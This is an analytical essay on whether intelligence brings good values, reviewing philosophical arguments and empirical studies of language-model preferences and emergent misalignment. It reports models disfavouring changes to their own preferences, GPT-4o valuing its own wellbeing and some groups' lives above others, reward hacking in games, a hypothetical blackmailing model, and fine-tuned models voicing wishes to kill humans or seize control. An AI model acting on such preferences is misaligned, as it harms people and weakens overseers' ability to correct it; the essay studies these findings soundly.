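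One objection to the orthogonality thesis is that great intelligence might bring moral beliefs that motivate an agent by themselves. Hume held that beliefs alone cannot motivate, but Bostrom describes three ways the thesis could survive even if Hume was wrong. The agent's existing desires might be strong enough to override its moral beliefs. The agent might be extremely intelligent and never acquire those beliefs. Or engineers might build a powerful planner with nothing resembling human beliefs and desires.

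The thesis can also hold if moral realism is true. Bostrom borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who imagined a man who cares about all his future pains and pleasures except those that fall on a Tuesday. He would choose agony on Tuesday over mild pain on Wednesday. Parfit thought this preference irrational. Bostrom takes no position on that, but points out that the man could still plan brilliantly. Similarly, an AI could plan superbly but lack whatever other ability it needs to grasp moral truths or respond to them.

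A critic can fairly say that such an AI would not be fully rational. Bostrom answers that it could still be very powerful, and that its power matters more for predicting what it will do than whether it counts as rational.

### The argument from moral truth

The strongest argument against orthogonality combines three claims, each of which has serious defenders:

1. Some moral claims are true independently of what anyone thinks or wants.
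2. A sufficiently intelligent agent would discover these truths.
3. An agent that knows what morality requires is motivated to do it, strongly enough to act.
4. Therefore, a sufficiently intelligent agent would act morally, whatever goals it started with.

The mathematician Olle Häggström calls the combination of the first three claims the "Moral Realism Tall Order". In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021), he accepts that if all three are true, most of the usual reasoning about dangerous superintelligence fails.

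The philosopher Leonard Dung, in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, cites a 2020 survey of professional philosophers that shows how popular the premises are. Among specialists in the nature of morality, 65 percent accepted or leaned toward moral realism and 41 percent toward motivational internalism. If the two opinions were unrelated, about 27 percent would hold both. Dung thinks realists are more likely than others to reject internalism, which would make the overlap smaller. Step 3 also requires a stronger claim than many internalists accept, because they allow other desires to outweigh moral motivation.

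Critics reject different steps. Antirealists deny step 1, and Häggström is highly sceptical of moral realism. Followers of Hume deny step 3. Bostrom can accept step 1 and still resist the conclusion. He can deny step 2 if grasping moral truths takes something besides intelligence, or deny step 3 if a stronger desire can outweigh the motivation to act morally. Huemer's historical argument, if it works, supports steps 1 and 2 but gives little support to step 3.

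Dung grants moral realism, moral knowledge and even an internalism without exceptions, and argues that it still does not follow that a superintelligence would be moral. A professor of ethics might write excellent papers and give wise advice but feel no motivation to behave well. Strong internalists don't usually deny that such a person could exist, but they say the professor is only using the words "cruelty is wrong" and doesn't sincerely judge that it is. A superintelligence might likewise say that killing is wrong while turning everyone into paperclips, and internalism would imply only that it had not made a real moral judgement.

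Dung's example shows that knowing a moral truth can mean two different things. Step 2 is plausible if it means being able to answer moral questions correctly, since a superintelligence should be good at answering questions, while step 3 is plausible if it means making a judgement that already includes some motivation. A defender could insist that a superintelligence would have the second kind of knowledge too, but the argument gives no reason to think that intelligence produces the motivation as well as the answers.

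Even if the argument succeeded, humans might not be safe. Häggström recalls a scenario from a later book by Bostrom, in which the true morality requires creating as much pleasure as possible. Human brains produce pleasure inefficiently, so a perfectly moral superintelligence might convert them, along with everything else, into matter that produces more. Bostrom suggested a compromise in which humans would keep the Milky Way and the rest of the accessible universe would be used to produce pleasure, but an AI that acted on moral truth would have no obvious reason to accept it.

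### Moral skill as part of general intelligence

Another argument is that moral ability is part of intelligence. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, argue that people who warn about superintelligence use the word "intelligence" in two senses. When these people say that AI may escape human control, they imagine general intelligence, a mind like a human's but better at almost everything. But they mean instrumental intelligence, which is skill at reaching a given goal, when they say that any level of intelligence can go with any goal.

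A generally intelligent mind can step back from a task and ask whether it is worth doing. An adult playing chess with a young child may decide that the point is for both to enjoy the game, and let the child win. A Go program that only considers moves on the board can't do this, but it also can't take over the world. To become dangerous, it would have to realize that it could bribe its opponent, or that it will lose if someone turns it off. Müller and Cannon ask why a program capable of these thoughts would never think that some things matter more than winning at Go. They consider any line between the two kinds of thought arbitrary.

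Häggström replies that the program could have both kinds of thought but would use them differently. It has a reason to use bribery and to stay switched on, because both help it win. It could also work out that killing people causes suffering or violates the Ten Commandments, and then ignore this because it cares only about Go. Dung argues more generally that the orthogonality thesis separates intelligence from goals but not from moral reasoning, so a superintelligence could write the best ethics papers in the world without wanting to follow their advice.

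This seems correct but incomplete. Müller and Cannon concede that the orthogonality thesis holds for instrumental intelligence and that a highly capable instrumental system could do great damage, and they say they may be wrong about the rest.

In *Ethical Learning, Natural and Artificial* (2020), the philosopher Peter Railton suggests that the ability to respond well to evidence and the ability to respond well to other people's interests may have a common origin. If so, engineers could not easily remove the second ability without damaging the first.

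Much of Railton's evidence comes from child development. Babies have to trust other people before they can check who is reliable, or they would never learn whom to trust. In their second year, they try to help a stranger who is struggling with a task, even without a reward. By three or four, they question rules from adults that seem harmful or unfair. Two-year-olds solve problems alone about as well as chimpanzees of the same age, and Railton credits much of humanity's later advantage to cooperation and shared learning. He also cites research in which psychopaths had trouble with attention, impulse control and foreseeing bad outcomes, including for themselves.

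Dung's distinction between moral reasoning and moral motivation is a better reply to Müller and Cannon than to Railton. Railton's claim is that the learning process that makes a mind clever may also make it considerate, not that a clever mind will reach moral conclusions and then obey them. Dung acknowledges that this claim is compatible with the letter of the orthogonality thesis but not with its spirit, because it leaves a bad superintelligence possible but makes good goals very probable.

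The main weakness of Railton's argument is that its evidence comes from one social species. Psychopathy might impair both foresight and concern for others without either depending on the other. Humans need adults when they are babies and partners when they are grown, but an AI that can run thousands of copies of itself may need no one else. People who cooperate within a group can also be cruel to outsiders, and Railton notes that children come to favor their own group as they get older. He thinks superintelligent machines should see that humans are more valuable as partners than as "peons or fodder", especially if people have let the machines "grow up socially". Whether they do depends on how developers train them, so his argument does not rest on intelligence alone.

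### Whether a trained mind would revise its goals

Many people find the single-minded paperclip maker unrealistic because developers train a modern AI rather than writing a goal into it, and the goals it learns might be open to change. Evolution shaped humans to reproduce, yet people use contraception and overcome instincts they decide are mistaken. An AI that had understood all of moral philosophy might question its training in the same way. The evolutionary biologist Patrik Lindenfors similarly asked Häggström why a brilliant paperclip maker could not recognize that preserving ecosystems is a better goal and switch to it.

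Häggström answers that comparing goals requires a standard. While the AI is still deciding, its only standard is its current goal of making paperclips, so it judges each choice by how many paperclips would result. Keeping the goal usually leads to more. The same reasoning gives an agent a motive to protect its goals from change.

An agent can sometimes have reason to change its final goal. Häggström imagines a stronger AI that threatens to destroy every paperclip unless the paperclip maker adopts ecosystem preservation as its goal, and promises in return to maintain a heap of 10<sup>17</sup> paperclips. The paperclip maker agrees because this will result in more paperclips. Bostrom adds that an agent might make keeping its promises a final goal so that others will trust it. In these cases, the agent changes its goal because doing so serves its old goal, not because it has discovered that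 the new one is better.

Häggström told Lindenfors that if the machine did switch for moral reasons, its real goal must all along have been something like making paperclips until a worthier goal turned up. He later admitted that this answer is slightly circular because it assumes that an intelligent agent can have a fixed final goal, which is part of what the two sides disagree about.

A trained AI might have many loosely held and conflicting values, as people do, rather than a single fixed goal. Bostrom suggests that humans let their values drift partly because they don't know exactly what those values are. An AI in that condition could change a great deal by reflecting, but it would still be using some of its values to judge others. An AI that already cared a little about suffering might come to care much more, but one that did not care at all would have no such concern to strengthen. As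 Hopster observed about people, wanting to be consistent does not determine which of two conflicting views will change. The outcome of such reflection would therefore depend on the starting values, contrary to the strong form of the convergence claim.

A moral realist can answer that reflection sometimes reveals reasons that nobody held before, much as a proof reveals a new theorem. Perhaps Parfit's man would see, if he thought hard enough, that Tuesdays are no different. This reply may be right, but it relies on the argument from moral truth and all of its premises. AI developers' use of training does not make those premises any more likely to be true.

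### Learning knowledge and values from the same text

In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, the cyberneticist Francis Heylighen (2026) argues that orthogonality fails for language models because they learn facts and values together, by predicting human text. Most authors write what their readers will find morally acceptable, so a model that has learned to continue their texts will tend to produce answers that are decent as well as correct. If someone asks it to design a system that maximizes paperclip production, it will suggest wire and machinery. Heylighen puts the probability that it would propose human flesh as a raw material at zero.

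He also argues more generally that intelligence needs values. A chess game offers about 30 moves at each of 60 turns, or roughly 4 × 10<sup>88</sup> possible games, and the real world offers far more possibilities, too many for any computer to check. An intelligent agent has to ignore almost everything and attend to what is relevant, and Heylighen thinks values do this filtering. An AI with one rigid goal would have no such filter, so it could never work out how to remove every obstacle to making paperclips.

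This shows at most that an agent needs some values, not that it needs good ones. Animals solve the same problem with values that serve their own survival, and Heylighen himself says that natural selection promotes selfishness. A sand-counting AI could learn from experience what tends to matter for counting sand. Programs such as AlphaZero beat every human at chess without examining all possible games, and no moral values guide their search. Heylighen could reply that chess is a closed world with fixed rules. Open-ended tasks may well require a richer set of values, but the reply doesn't show which values those are.

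Heylighen's point about text is stronger, but it supports the idea that values converge because of training data rather than intelligence. If models are decent because they imitate mostly decent authors, a model that learned from different texts could be just as capable and have worse values. More intelligence might help a model apply the values it has absorbed, and Heylighen cites research suggesting that models get better at moral reasoning as their general reasoning improves. But he also says that AI has no inherent values, only preferences acquired from its designers, its users and its training.

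The argument therefore gives some support to the weak form of the convergence claim for models that learn mainly from human writing. It may give less support for models that acquire more of their ability from rewards, because those rewards can favor conduct that decent authors would condemn. Heylighen accepts that a model might try to save a user's job by looking for material to blackmail the user's boss, but he expects developers to prevent this with safeguards. If those safeguards are necessary, absorbing human values from text is not enough.

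Elon Musk offered a different reason for optimism in a 2023 Fox News interview. He said that an AI that cared about understanding the universe would be unlikely to wipe out humans, because they are an interesting part of it. That doesn't follow, since scientists often dissect the animals that interest them. Musk had also promoted Grok, the chatbot made by his company xAI, as truth-seeking, but in July 2025 it praised Hitler and posted antisemitic remarks on the social network X. xAI apologized and blamed a change in the code around the model, including instructions that told Grok not to be afraid of offending people. The company said the underlying model was not at fault. If so, Grok's conduct became much worse with no loss of intelligence.

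### A test of widespread, accurate and motivational convergence

In *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill ask whether humans with superintelligent advisers would converge on good values. The essay is from Forethought, a research group that studies how to prepare for advanced AI. They report that a surprising number of people who read their drafts expected that, given the right conditions, even a global dictator would work out what is truly valuable and then pursue it.

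Their own test requires most people with power to understand what really makes the future good and to want to bring it about. Their motive must be a wish to do what is best, whatever that turns out to be. Someone who helps the poor, and would keep doing so even after learning that something else did more good, does not have this motive.

Moorhouse and MacAskill think convergence of this kind is unlikely whether or not moral realism is true. If realism is true, the correct morality may be very far from what people now want, and could seem alien to them. If moral beliefs also motivate people to act on them, people may avoid learning truths that would make them give up what they value, as some people avoid hearing how much they ought to give to charity. If not, people may learn the truth and ignore it.

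If moral realism is false, nothing outside people's own values would make them agree. Two people could both become utilitarians and still disagree about which experiences are best. They would also have to choose how to reflect, such as how much to trust their first intuitions, and different choices would lead to different conclusions.

Today's widespread agreement on the value of health and wealth is a poor guide to whether people would agree after much more moral reflection, because both are useful for almost any purpose. People have also done very little moral reflection so far. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare them to walkers who start together and are still close after ten metres, but may be far apart after a hundred miles.

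They also consider whether extreme wealth would make people more altruistic, since it could satisfy their selfish wants with plenty left over. The evidence is not promising. The world's billionaires own about $16 trillion, which would bring in about $800 billion a year at a 5 percent return. They give away about $50 billion a year, or about 6 percent of that income.

Moorhouse and MacAskill ask whether the future will achieve most of the value it could, and they think only a narrow range of futures would. A world could fail this very demanding test and still be much better than the present one. An AI could likewise fall far short of perfect values without endangering anyone.

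They also do not conclude that AI systems would have worse values than humans. They think it fairly unlikely that humans would agree with one another after reflection while AIs did not, because shared human preferences are too vague to settle such precise questions. They find it more plausible either that almost no one would converge or that many humans, AIs and even aliens would, because something about moral truth or experience itself led them to the same values. They recommend acting mainly as if broad convergence were possible, since people can do more good if it is, but this reasoning does not make convergence more likely.

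### From what is possible to what is likely

Even if almost any goal is possible and very few are compatible with human survival, it doesn't follow that a superintelligence will almost certainly have a deadly one. People who argue that it does are treating an AI's goal as a random draw from all possible goals, but AI developers aim for good behavior. Similarly, as Moorhouse and MacAskill point out, very few ways of shaping metal produce an aircraft, but aircraft are common because engineers aim to build them.

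Developers may fail to give a system the values they intend. Dung describes game-playing systems that found ways to collect points without playing properly, for instance by moving in circles indefinitely. He argues that developers can train a system to pursue almost any reward, but leaves open whether this remains true for the wide range of complex tasks that a superintelligence could perform. The orthogonality thesis does not settle these questions about training. Bostrom made a separate claim about engineering, that it would be easier to build an AI with a simple goal like counting sand than one with humanlike values. Language models are now some evidence against that claim, since they learn a good deal of human morality from text.

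Believers in convergence make the same mistake in reverse when they describe a way intelligence could lead to goodness and then treat it as the expected outcome. Häggström suggests one possibility between the two extremes, in which a superintelligence that revises its goals could end up with one of several stable sets of goals, depending on where it started. Developers would then have less freedom than the orthogonality thesis implies, but their choices would still matter.

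A simple calculation shows how much depends on the missing probabilities. Let *p* be the chance that the argument from moral truth is sound and that the true morality favors human survival. Let *q* be the chance that a superintelligence would have dangerous goals if that is not so. The overall chance of dangerous goals is then:

(1 − *p*) × *q*

If *p* is 30 percent, the result is 7 percent when *q* is 10 percent and 63 percent when *q* is 90 percent. Someone who completely rejected the argument from moral truth would get 10 and 90 percent. Most of the disagreement about risk therefore comes from *q*, and estimating *q* requires evidence about the values AI systems acquire as they become more capable.

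## The finding that language models' preferences grow alike with capability

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 language models to choose between thousands of pairs of outcomes, to test whether models' values change with capability. The more capable models made more similar choices, as the weak form of the convergence claim would predict. But the researchers found both good and bad preferences, and they attributed the similarity to the models having learned from much the same text.

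### Turning choices into utilities

The researchers wrote 500 short outcomes, including "You receive a kayak", a 10 percent fall in global poverty and a devastating asteroid impact. They showed each model two outcomes at a time and asked which state of the world it would prefer. The model could answer only "A" or "B", so preferring an outcome here only means picking it more often. They tested 18 open models, which anyone can download, and 5 proprietary ones. Each model answered each question 20 times, with the options swapped half the time.

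Since 500 outcomes make 124,750 possible pairs, the researchers asked about only 8,965 of them, concentrating on close calls. From the answers they estimated each outcome's utility, a number for how highly the model ranks it. Models do not always give the same answer, so the utility of an outcome x varies at random around an average μ(x), with a standard deviation of σ(x). The probability that the model picks x over y is then:

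P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) ÷ √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

The function Φ uses the bell curve to turn the number in brackets into a probability. It gives 50 percent for 0, 84 percent for 1 and 98 percent for 2. Suppose the fall in poverty has an average utility of 1.5 and a standard deviation of 0.6, while the kayak has 0.3 and 0.8. The number in brackets is 1.2 ÷ √(0.36 + 0.64), or 1.2, and Φ(1.2) is 0.88. The model should therefore choose the fall in poverty about 18 times out of 20. In practice, an algorithm starts from the choices and adjusts the averages and standard deviations until the predicted probabilities match the choices.

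The utilities for GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, predicted 92 percent of its choices on pairs that the algorithm had not used. If the model had chosen at random, they would have predicted about 50 percent. Larger models also made fewer circular choices, such as preferring x to y, y to z and z to x. In the largest, fewer than 1 percent of the sampled triples were circular.

### Measuring how alike two models are

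Each model now has a list of 500 utilities. To compare two lists, u and v, the researchers used cosine similarity:

similarity = (u₁v₁ + u₂v₂ + … + u₅₀₀v₅₀₀) ÷ (length of u × length of v)

The length of a list is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. With only three outcomes, a model with utilities of 1, 0 and −1 has a similarity of 1 to a model with 2, 0 and −2, because the proportions are the same. Its similarity to a model with 1, −1 and 0 is 0.5, and its similarity to a model with −1, 0 and 1 is −1. The score measures only how similar the models' preferences are, so two models that both ranked the asteroid impact first could still have a similarity of 1.

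The researchers measured capability by scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge. Among 21 of the models, the higher two models scored, the more similar their utilities tended to be. The researchers also compared each model with the four closest to it in score. The spread of utilities within these groups fell as scores rose, with a correlation of −0.98.

That correlation is almost perfect partly because neighboring groups share most of their models, so the spread is bound to change smoothly from one group to the next. The 21 models also came from only four developers, so they amount to far fewer than 21 independent tests.

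Some of the rise in similarity may also come from weaker models having no settled preferences. They were less decisive and more often gave the same letter when the options were swapped. If two weak models had the same underlying ranking but half of the variation in their measured utilities was noise, those utilities would have a correlation of only about 0.5. If the noise fell to 5 percent, the correlation would rise to 0.95 without any change in the models' values. But noise can't explain why the strongest models, which had clear preferences, largely agreed with one another.

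In the later version of their paper, for the NeurIPS 2025 machine learning conference, Mazeika and colleagues also caution that the questions do not specify the current state of the world, so each model may assume a different one. A model that assumes cancer has already been cured might give little weight to news of a cure, even if it values patients' health as much as other models do. They found little sign that this distorts results in practice but think it could matter when comparing models.

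### What the more capable models preferred

| Measure | Correlation with MMLU score |
|---|---|
| Preference for outcomes that give the AI coercive power | −0.64 |
| Preference for outcomes that give the AI other kinds of power | 0.12 |
| Preference for outcomes in which AIs like itself multiply | 0.20 |
| Acceptance of changes to its own preferences | −0.64 |
| Open-ended answers that match its highest utility | 0.87 |

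The result for coercive power, which relies on physical force, is the strongest support for convergence. More capable models tended to rank outcomes involving it lower, although a few high scorers still ranked them highly. The models' interest in other kinds of power was moderate and changed little with capability.

More capable models were also less willing to have their preferences changed, and this correlation was just as strong. The researchers measured this unwillingness by adding outcomes in which the model's preference between two things reverses in the future. A reversal is more severe if the gap between the model's utilities for the two things is larger. More capable models were more likely to rank severe reversals low.

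This is not clearly a bad sign. A model that would rather save a child than receive a coffee mug ought to dislike a future in which it prefers the mug. It becomes a problem when a model's values are wrong and its developers need to correct them, a possibility that *Claude's Constitution* takes seriously. The experiment measured only stated preferences, and Mazeika and colleagues note that it does not show current models actively resisting correction.

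The most disturbing result was that GPT-4o seemed to value some people's lives much more than others'. The researchers asked about saving different numbers of people from different groups and fitted a curve for each group:

U(N) = a × ln(N) + b

Here *N* is the number of people, *a* shows how much the model responds to larger numbers, and *b* shows how highly it ranks the group. The exchange rate between two groups is the ratio of their numbers at which the model assigns them equal utility. By this measure, GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life and roughly ten Christian lives for one atheist life. It also ranked its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American.

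These ratios depend heavily on *a*, which measures how much the model's preferences respond to the number of people involved. If two groups have the same *a*, the exchange rate is e raised to the power of (difference in *b* ÷ *a*). A difference of 0.5 in *b* gives a ratio of 1.6 when *a* is 1, but 12 when *a* is 0.2. A model with a mild preference between two groups can therefore appear to value one far more than the other because its preferences change little with the number of people. The published ratios are also mainly for GPT-4o, so they are weaker evidence than the other results about what capable models have in common.

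The researchers also compared the models' rankings of 150 US policy proposals with rankings that a language model produced while imitating politicians. Most of the AI models had similar political preferences, consistent with earlier reports that language models lean left. Whether that is good depends on one's politics, but it means that models can agree closely on questions that divide informed people.

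### Shared training data as the explanation

Mazeika and colleagues suggest that the models' preferences converge because developers train the models on overlapping text. More capable models learn similar facts from that text, and they may learn similar values too. This remains a hypothesis, because the researchers did not test it by training equally capable models on different text.

Some of their other results fit the idea that models learn their preferences from human writing. When offered $1,000 now or a larger sum later, the more capable models came closer to hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward loses value quickly over the first months of delay and more slowly after that. People also discount the future this way, although it can make them abandon a plan just because time has passed. A consistent agent would discount at a constant rate, and the more capable models came no closer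 to doing so. Capability seems to have brought them closer to a human habit rather than to a more rational standard.

A capable model can also express very different values on request. When the researchers told one model to answer as various politicians, its utilities as Bernie Sanders had a correlation of 0.98 with its utilities as Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, but only 0.13 with its utilities as Donald Trump. The model was equally capable in all three roles. They also fine-tuned a small model to match the choices of a simulated citizens' assembly, which raised its agreement with the assembly on new questions from 73 to 91 percent.

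If shared text is the main cause, the similarity supports only Heylighen's narrower argument about values absorbed from human writing, not the claim that intelligence itself improves values. More capable models would absorb those values more accurately, including the bad ones.

Believers in convergence could reply that human text contains good moral arguments as well as opinions, and that only capable models can follow the arguments. This might explain why models turned against coercive power. But following good moral arguments would also have to explain the unequal exchange rates, which no such argument supports. A model trained to imitate text could pick up both the opposition to coercive power and the unequal rates from its sources.

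### Criticisms of the method

Critics objected that a person forced to choose between two strange outcomes might reject the question but pick one anyway, so the answer might reveal little about what that person would do in real life. Economists often use forced choices despite this problem, and the statistical model treats an even split between the two options as indifference. Indifference would not explain why a language model's choices are so consistent, but consistent answers to a questionnaire may still be a poor guide to how the model would act.

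The order of the options also affects the answers. When GPT-4o had no clear preference, it tended to choose "A", while Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to choose "B". Mazeika and colleagues argue that this is how models express indifference. For example, GPT-4o answered "A" in both orders when choosing between $3,000 and a car. It always took the money when they raised the sum to $10,000, and always took the car when they lowered it to $1,000. Counting a repeated "A" as a tie also made the utilities better at predicting other choices. Their explanation is convincing for close choices like this one, but it doesn't show that every order effect has the same cause.

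Wording is a more serious problem. The researchers translated the questions into six other languages, changed the spelling and the option labels, and placed the questions after long programming tasks. The utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini stayed much the same. But these changes preserved the questions' meaning, which critics thought was unclear. A model might choose the news that would be more welcome, not the person it would rather save. News that doctors have saved an American from malaria also suggests that malaria has reached the United States, so it could be less welcome than similar news from Nigeria, even to someone who values both lives equally.

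One critic reran the experiment with options that also stated who would die. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini showed much weaker preferences between nationalities and between religions. The lead author, Mantas Mazeika, replied that the original questions were about terminal illness, which exists everywhere, so the malaria example did not apply. This reply answers the malaria example but does not explain why clearer wording changed the results so much.

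Mazeika also told critics that letting models reason before answering brought the exchange rates "much closer to 1", which would mean that they valued lives more equally. Mazeika said the team would soon add this result to the paper, but the NeurIPS version omits it and still reports the ten-to-one ratios. If the result holds up, it helps the optimists, because it suggests that some of the bias comes from hasty answers. It could also mean that a model with time to think recognizes a sensitive question and gives the approved answer. According to Mazeika and colleagues, a model may deny favoring one country's people when asked directly, even though its choices show that it does.

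It also remains unclear whether the utilities predict what models do. The largest models gave their highest-utility answer to more than 60 percent of open-ended questions, such as which painting they would save from a museum fire. This shows that their answers are consistent across two kinds of hypothetical question, but it is much weaker evidence about how an AI system would act if real lives depended on its choice.

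### Separating size, training and developer

The models in *Utility Engineering* date from 2024 or earlier. In *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026), Zhang, Chen and colleagues asked 106 models, including newer ones, 150,000 questions each. They compared the answers with those of about 95,000 people in the World Values Survey, using ten basic values identified by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, such as benevolence, security and power.

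The leading models again clustered tightly, but far from the average human. Most were further from the country they most resembled than the two most different countries were from each other. The proprietary models, which tend to be more capable, had an average distance of 0.98 from the human average, compared with 0.75 for the open ones and a typical distance of 0.53 between people. Models can therefore become more like one another without becoming more like us. Their distance from the average human doesn't mean that their values are bad, since a model with better values than most people would also be far from the average.

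This clustering does not seem to require a larger model. Llama3.1-8B's answers clustered more tightly than Llama-7B's, and Qwen3-8B's more tightly than Qwen-7B's, although the models in each pair have nearly the same number of weights. Newer models are usually more capable, so this comparison separates the effect of training from the effect of size, but not from the effect of capability.

Comparing models before and after instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow instructions, comes closer to doing that. The tuning made answers more uniform and moved their average in a direction that depended on the developer. It moved Qwen models almost directly toward the human average and early Llama models in a rather different direction. If intelligence led every model toward the same values, the developer's choice of training should matter less.

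The developer also seems to matter more than capability in some cases. GPT-3.5 Turbo is much weaker than GPT-5, but their distances from the human average were similar, at 1.08 and 0.97. Claude Opus 4.6, another highly capable model, was much closer to the average, at 0.61.

*Value Portrait* (Han, Choi and colleagues, 2025) gives a partly different picture of what models value. The researchers generated 520 replies to real questions that people had put to chatbots, online forums and an advice column. They asked 681 people, about 46 for each reply, how similar the replies were to their own thoughts. These people also completed a standard values questionnaire, so the researchers could tell which replies appealed to people with particular values. They then asked 44 models to rate the same replies.

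Most of the models gave high priority to benevolence, security and self-direction, and low priority to power, achievement and tradition, which is encouraging. Larger models had more distinct priorities, while smaller ones scored about the same on every value, which fits the suggestion that weak models have few settled preferences. Han and colleagues attribute the shared pattern to instruction and safety training, while Mazeika and colleagues emphasized pre-training. Both explanations could be right, and neither requires intelligence alone to improve values.

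Both surveys found that models resemble one another, but they differ on which values models hold most strongly. Zhang and colleagues list stimulation, the desire for novelty and excitement, as the leading value in 9 of 12 proprietary models. Benevolence was among the top three in only one of the 12, and security in none. On the questions in *Value Portrait*, models scored roughly neutral on stimulation. The surveys used different models and methods, so both could be right, but neither ranking is reliable enough to show that capable models converge on good values.

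### Whether the preferences are coherent

All of these comparisons assume that a model has fairly stable preferences. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) tested this assumption in *Incoherent Values?*, using 100 outcomes from *Utility Engineering*. They made seven versions of each outcome, from worst to best. One set ranged from a person feeling a faint flicker of contentment to that person feeling happier than ever before.

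The models ranked two versions of the same outcome correctly 97.3 percent of the time, according to a summary of the results in *Incoherent Values?* by MINT, the lab behind the study. The researchers then compared all seven versions with something unrelated, such as saving an alligator's life. A coherent model should choose the human's happiness at least as often when it is greater. On average, the models' choices followed this rule in only 59.5 percent of the comparisons.

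This is a strict test, because one small dip anywhere among the seven versions counts as a failure. With 20 answers per version, as in the alligator example, some dips will occur by chance. Random answers would almost never pass, so the models do have preferences, but less orderly ones than *Utility Engineering* suggested. This disorder casts more doubt on exact exchange rates than on the broad finding that models rank many outcomes similarly.

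Capability alone did not make models coherent. GPT-5.4 scored at most 58.6 percent, about the same as the far smaller Ministral-3B. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, reached 80.1 percent. Ajayi and colleagues found that models were more coherent when they had time to reason.

Post-training made an even larger difference. The base version of GLM-4.5, which had only been pre-trained, scored 10.1 percent, while the post-trained version scored over 70 percent. MINT takes this as strong evidence that a base model contains many possible personas and that post-training selects among them. If that is right, a capable model's stable values depend largely on which persona its developers select, and they could have selected a worse one.

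## Experiments that change a model's values and leave its ability intact

Surveys compare finished models, which differ in size, training text and developer. Researchers can control for these differences by training copies of one model in different ways and comparing how they behave. The copies start with the same knowledge and skills, so if they then treat people very differently, their ability did not determine their values.

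These experiments test the strong form of the convergence claim more directly. If today's models were intelligent enough to become good however their makers trained them, bad training should have little effect on their values, and the least effect on the most capable models. The test works only if a model's ability stays about the same and its behavior changes in situations unlike the training. A model that writes bad code after being trained on bad code has learned a skill, which is little evidence about its values.

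### Insecure code and broad misbehavior

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, meaning they trained the already trained model further on a smaller set of examples. The examples were computer code with security flaws and contained nothing about violence or power. But when people later asked the model about unrelated subjects, it sometimes expressed a wish to kill humans or take over the world. A copy fine-tuned on secure code did not. The researchers gave the name emergent misalignment to broad bad behavior that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow flawed task.

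The effect is less common than the usual figure, a misalignment rate of 20 percent, suggests. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, point out that this figure comes from eight questions that Betley and colleagues chose after testing because the model's behavior on them was interesting. On the 48 questions that Betley and colleagues had fixed in advance, the rate was 6 percent.

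Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment on GPT-4o and 12 open models, the largest of which has 671 billion weights. They trained one copy of each model on insecure code and another on secure code, using 5,400 examples for the open models. They used LoRA, which trains a small set of extra weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. They then gave each copy 240 unfinished sentences on subjects such as deception, violence and power, worded to avoid inviting a bad answer. Another AI model scored the completions from 0 to 10, where 10 is fully aligned. One sentence began with the speaker being betrayed by someone they had trusted. In the completion from the secure copy of DeepSeek-V3.1, a Chinese model, the speaker ended the friendship, while in the insecure copy's completion the speaker tracked the person down with a gun.

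Emergent misalignment is measured by the gap between the two copies' scores, because any fine-tuning, even on secure code, can make a model behave a little worse. Only two of the 12 open models, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, showed a clear gap in both training runs. Three more showed a clear gap in one run, and the other seven in neither.

| Model | Weights (billions) | Average gap (points out of 10) |
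|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671 | 3.7 |
| GPT-4o | about 200 (estimate) | 2.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 671 | 1.8 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 70 | 1.5 |
| Qwen3-235B | 235 | 1.1 |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 30 | 0.7 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 20 | −1.0 |

### Whether ability stayed the same

Schreiber and Goldstein measured how well the open models learned to write insecure code, a much narrower skill than general ability. But the copy trained on secure code had the same amount of training, so if fine-tuning itself reduced general ability, both copies should have lost some. Insecure code may still damage general ability more than secure code does, and ruling that out would require testing general knowledge before and after fine-tuning.

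Better evidence comes from tracking a model through a single training run. Schreiber and Goldstein saved the open models at intervals and tested each version. In one run, DeepSeek-V3.1 had acquired 93 percent of the coding skill by step 8 of 40, with no significant gap in alignment. Over the remaining steps it gained very little skill, but its behavior toward people became much worse.

The effect can even occur without training. Schreiber and Goldstein cite an experiment by Afonin and colleagues, who only placed bad examples in the model's prompt. With examples from medicine and security, 2 to 17 percent of the answers to unrelated questions were misaligned, while examples of insecure code had no effect. The model's weights did not change, so it lost none of its knowledge.

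These results fit the orthogonality thesis. They show that, at the level of GPT-4o or DeepSeek-V3.1, a few thousand examples can change whether a model behaves well or badly while leaving its skills much the same. They don't prove the thesis for superintelligence.

### Why the effect was stronger in larger models

Across the 13 models, model size correlated with the size of the gap at 0.67. When Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned 12 models on reckless medical advice instead of code, the correlation rose to 0.90. If size is a fair guide to intelligence, these correlations are the opposite of what the strong form predicts.

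I would not put too much weight on the exact figures.

The correlation depends mainly on the few models with 200 billion weights or more, which come from three developers. Schreiber and Goldstein also cite an earlier study of models with up to 32 billion weights. The larger models in that study were, if anything, less misaligned, though that result could have been due to chance.

Factors other than size also affect the gap. DeepSeek-V3.1 and its base version have the same number of weights, but the gap was twice as large in the post-trained model. In general, models that behaved better at the start got worse by more. Perhaps post-training gives a model good behavior that further training can weaken, although Schreiber and Goldstein caution that these models may just be more sensitive to fine-tuning of any kind.

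Size plausibly matters because larger models draw broader lessons from their examples. A small model may learn only to write dangerous code, while a large one also learns what sort of author would hand it over without a warning. *Claude's Constitution* states the expectation that narrow lessons will spread in much this way. If this explanation is right, greater ability strengthens the effects of training without making them better.

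Some evidence here favors convergence. Bad code, bad medical advice and threats of violence seem to be linked inside a model. Schreiber and Goldstein cite research by Giordani and colleagues which found that misaligned behavior lies along a single shared direction in a model's internal activity. Good traits may be linked too, in which case a little good training might improve many of them at once.

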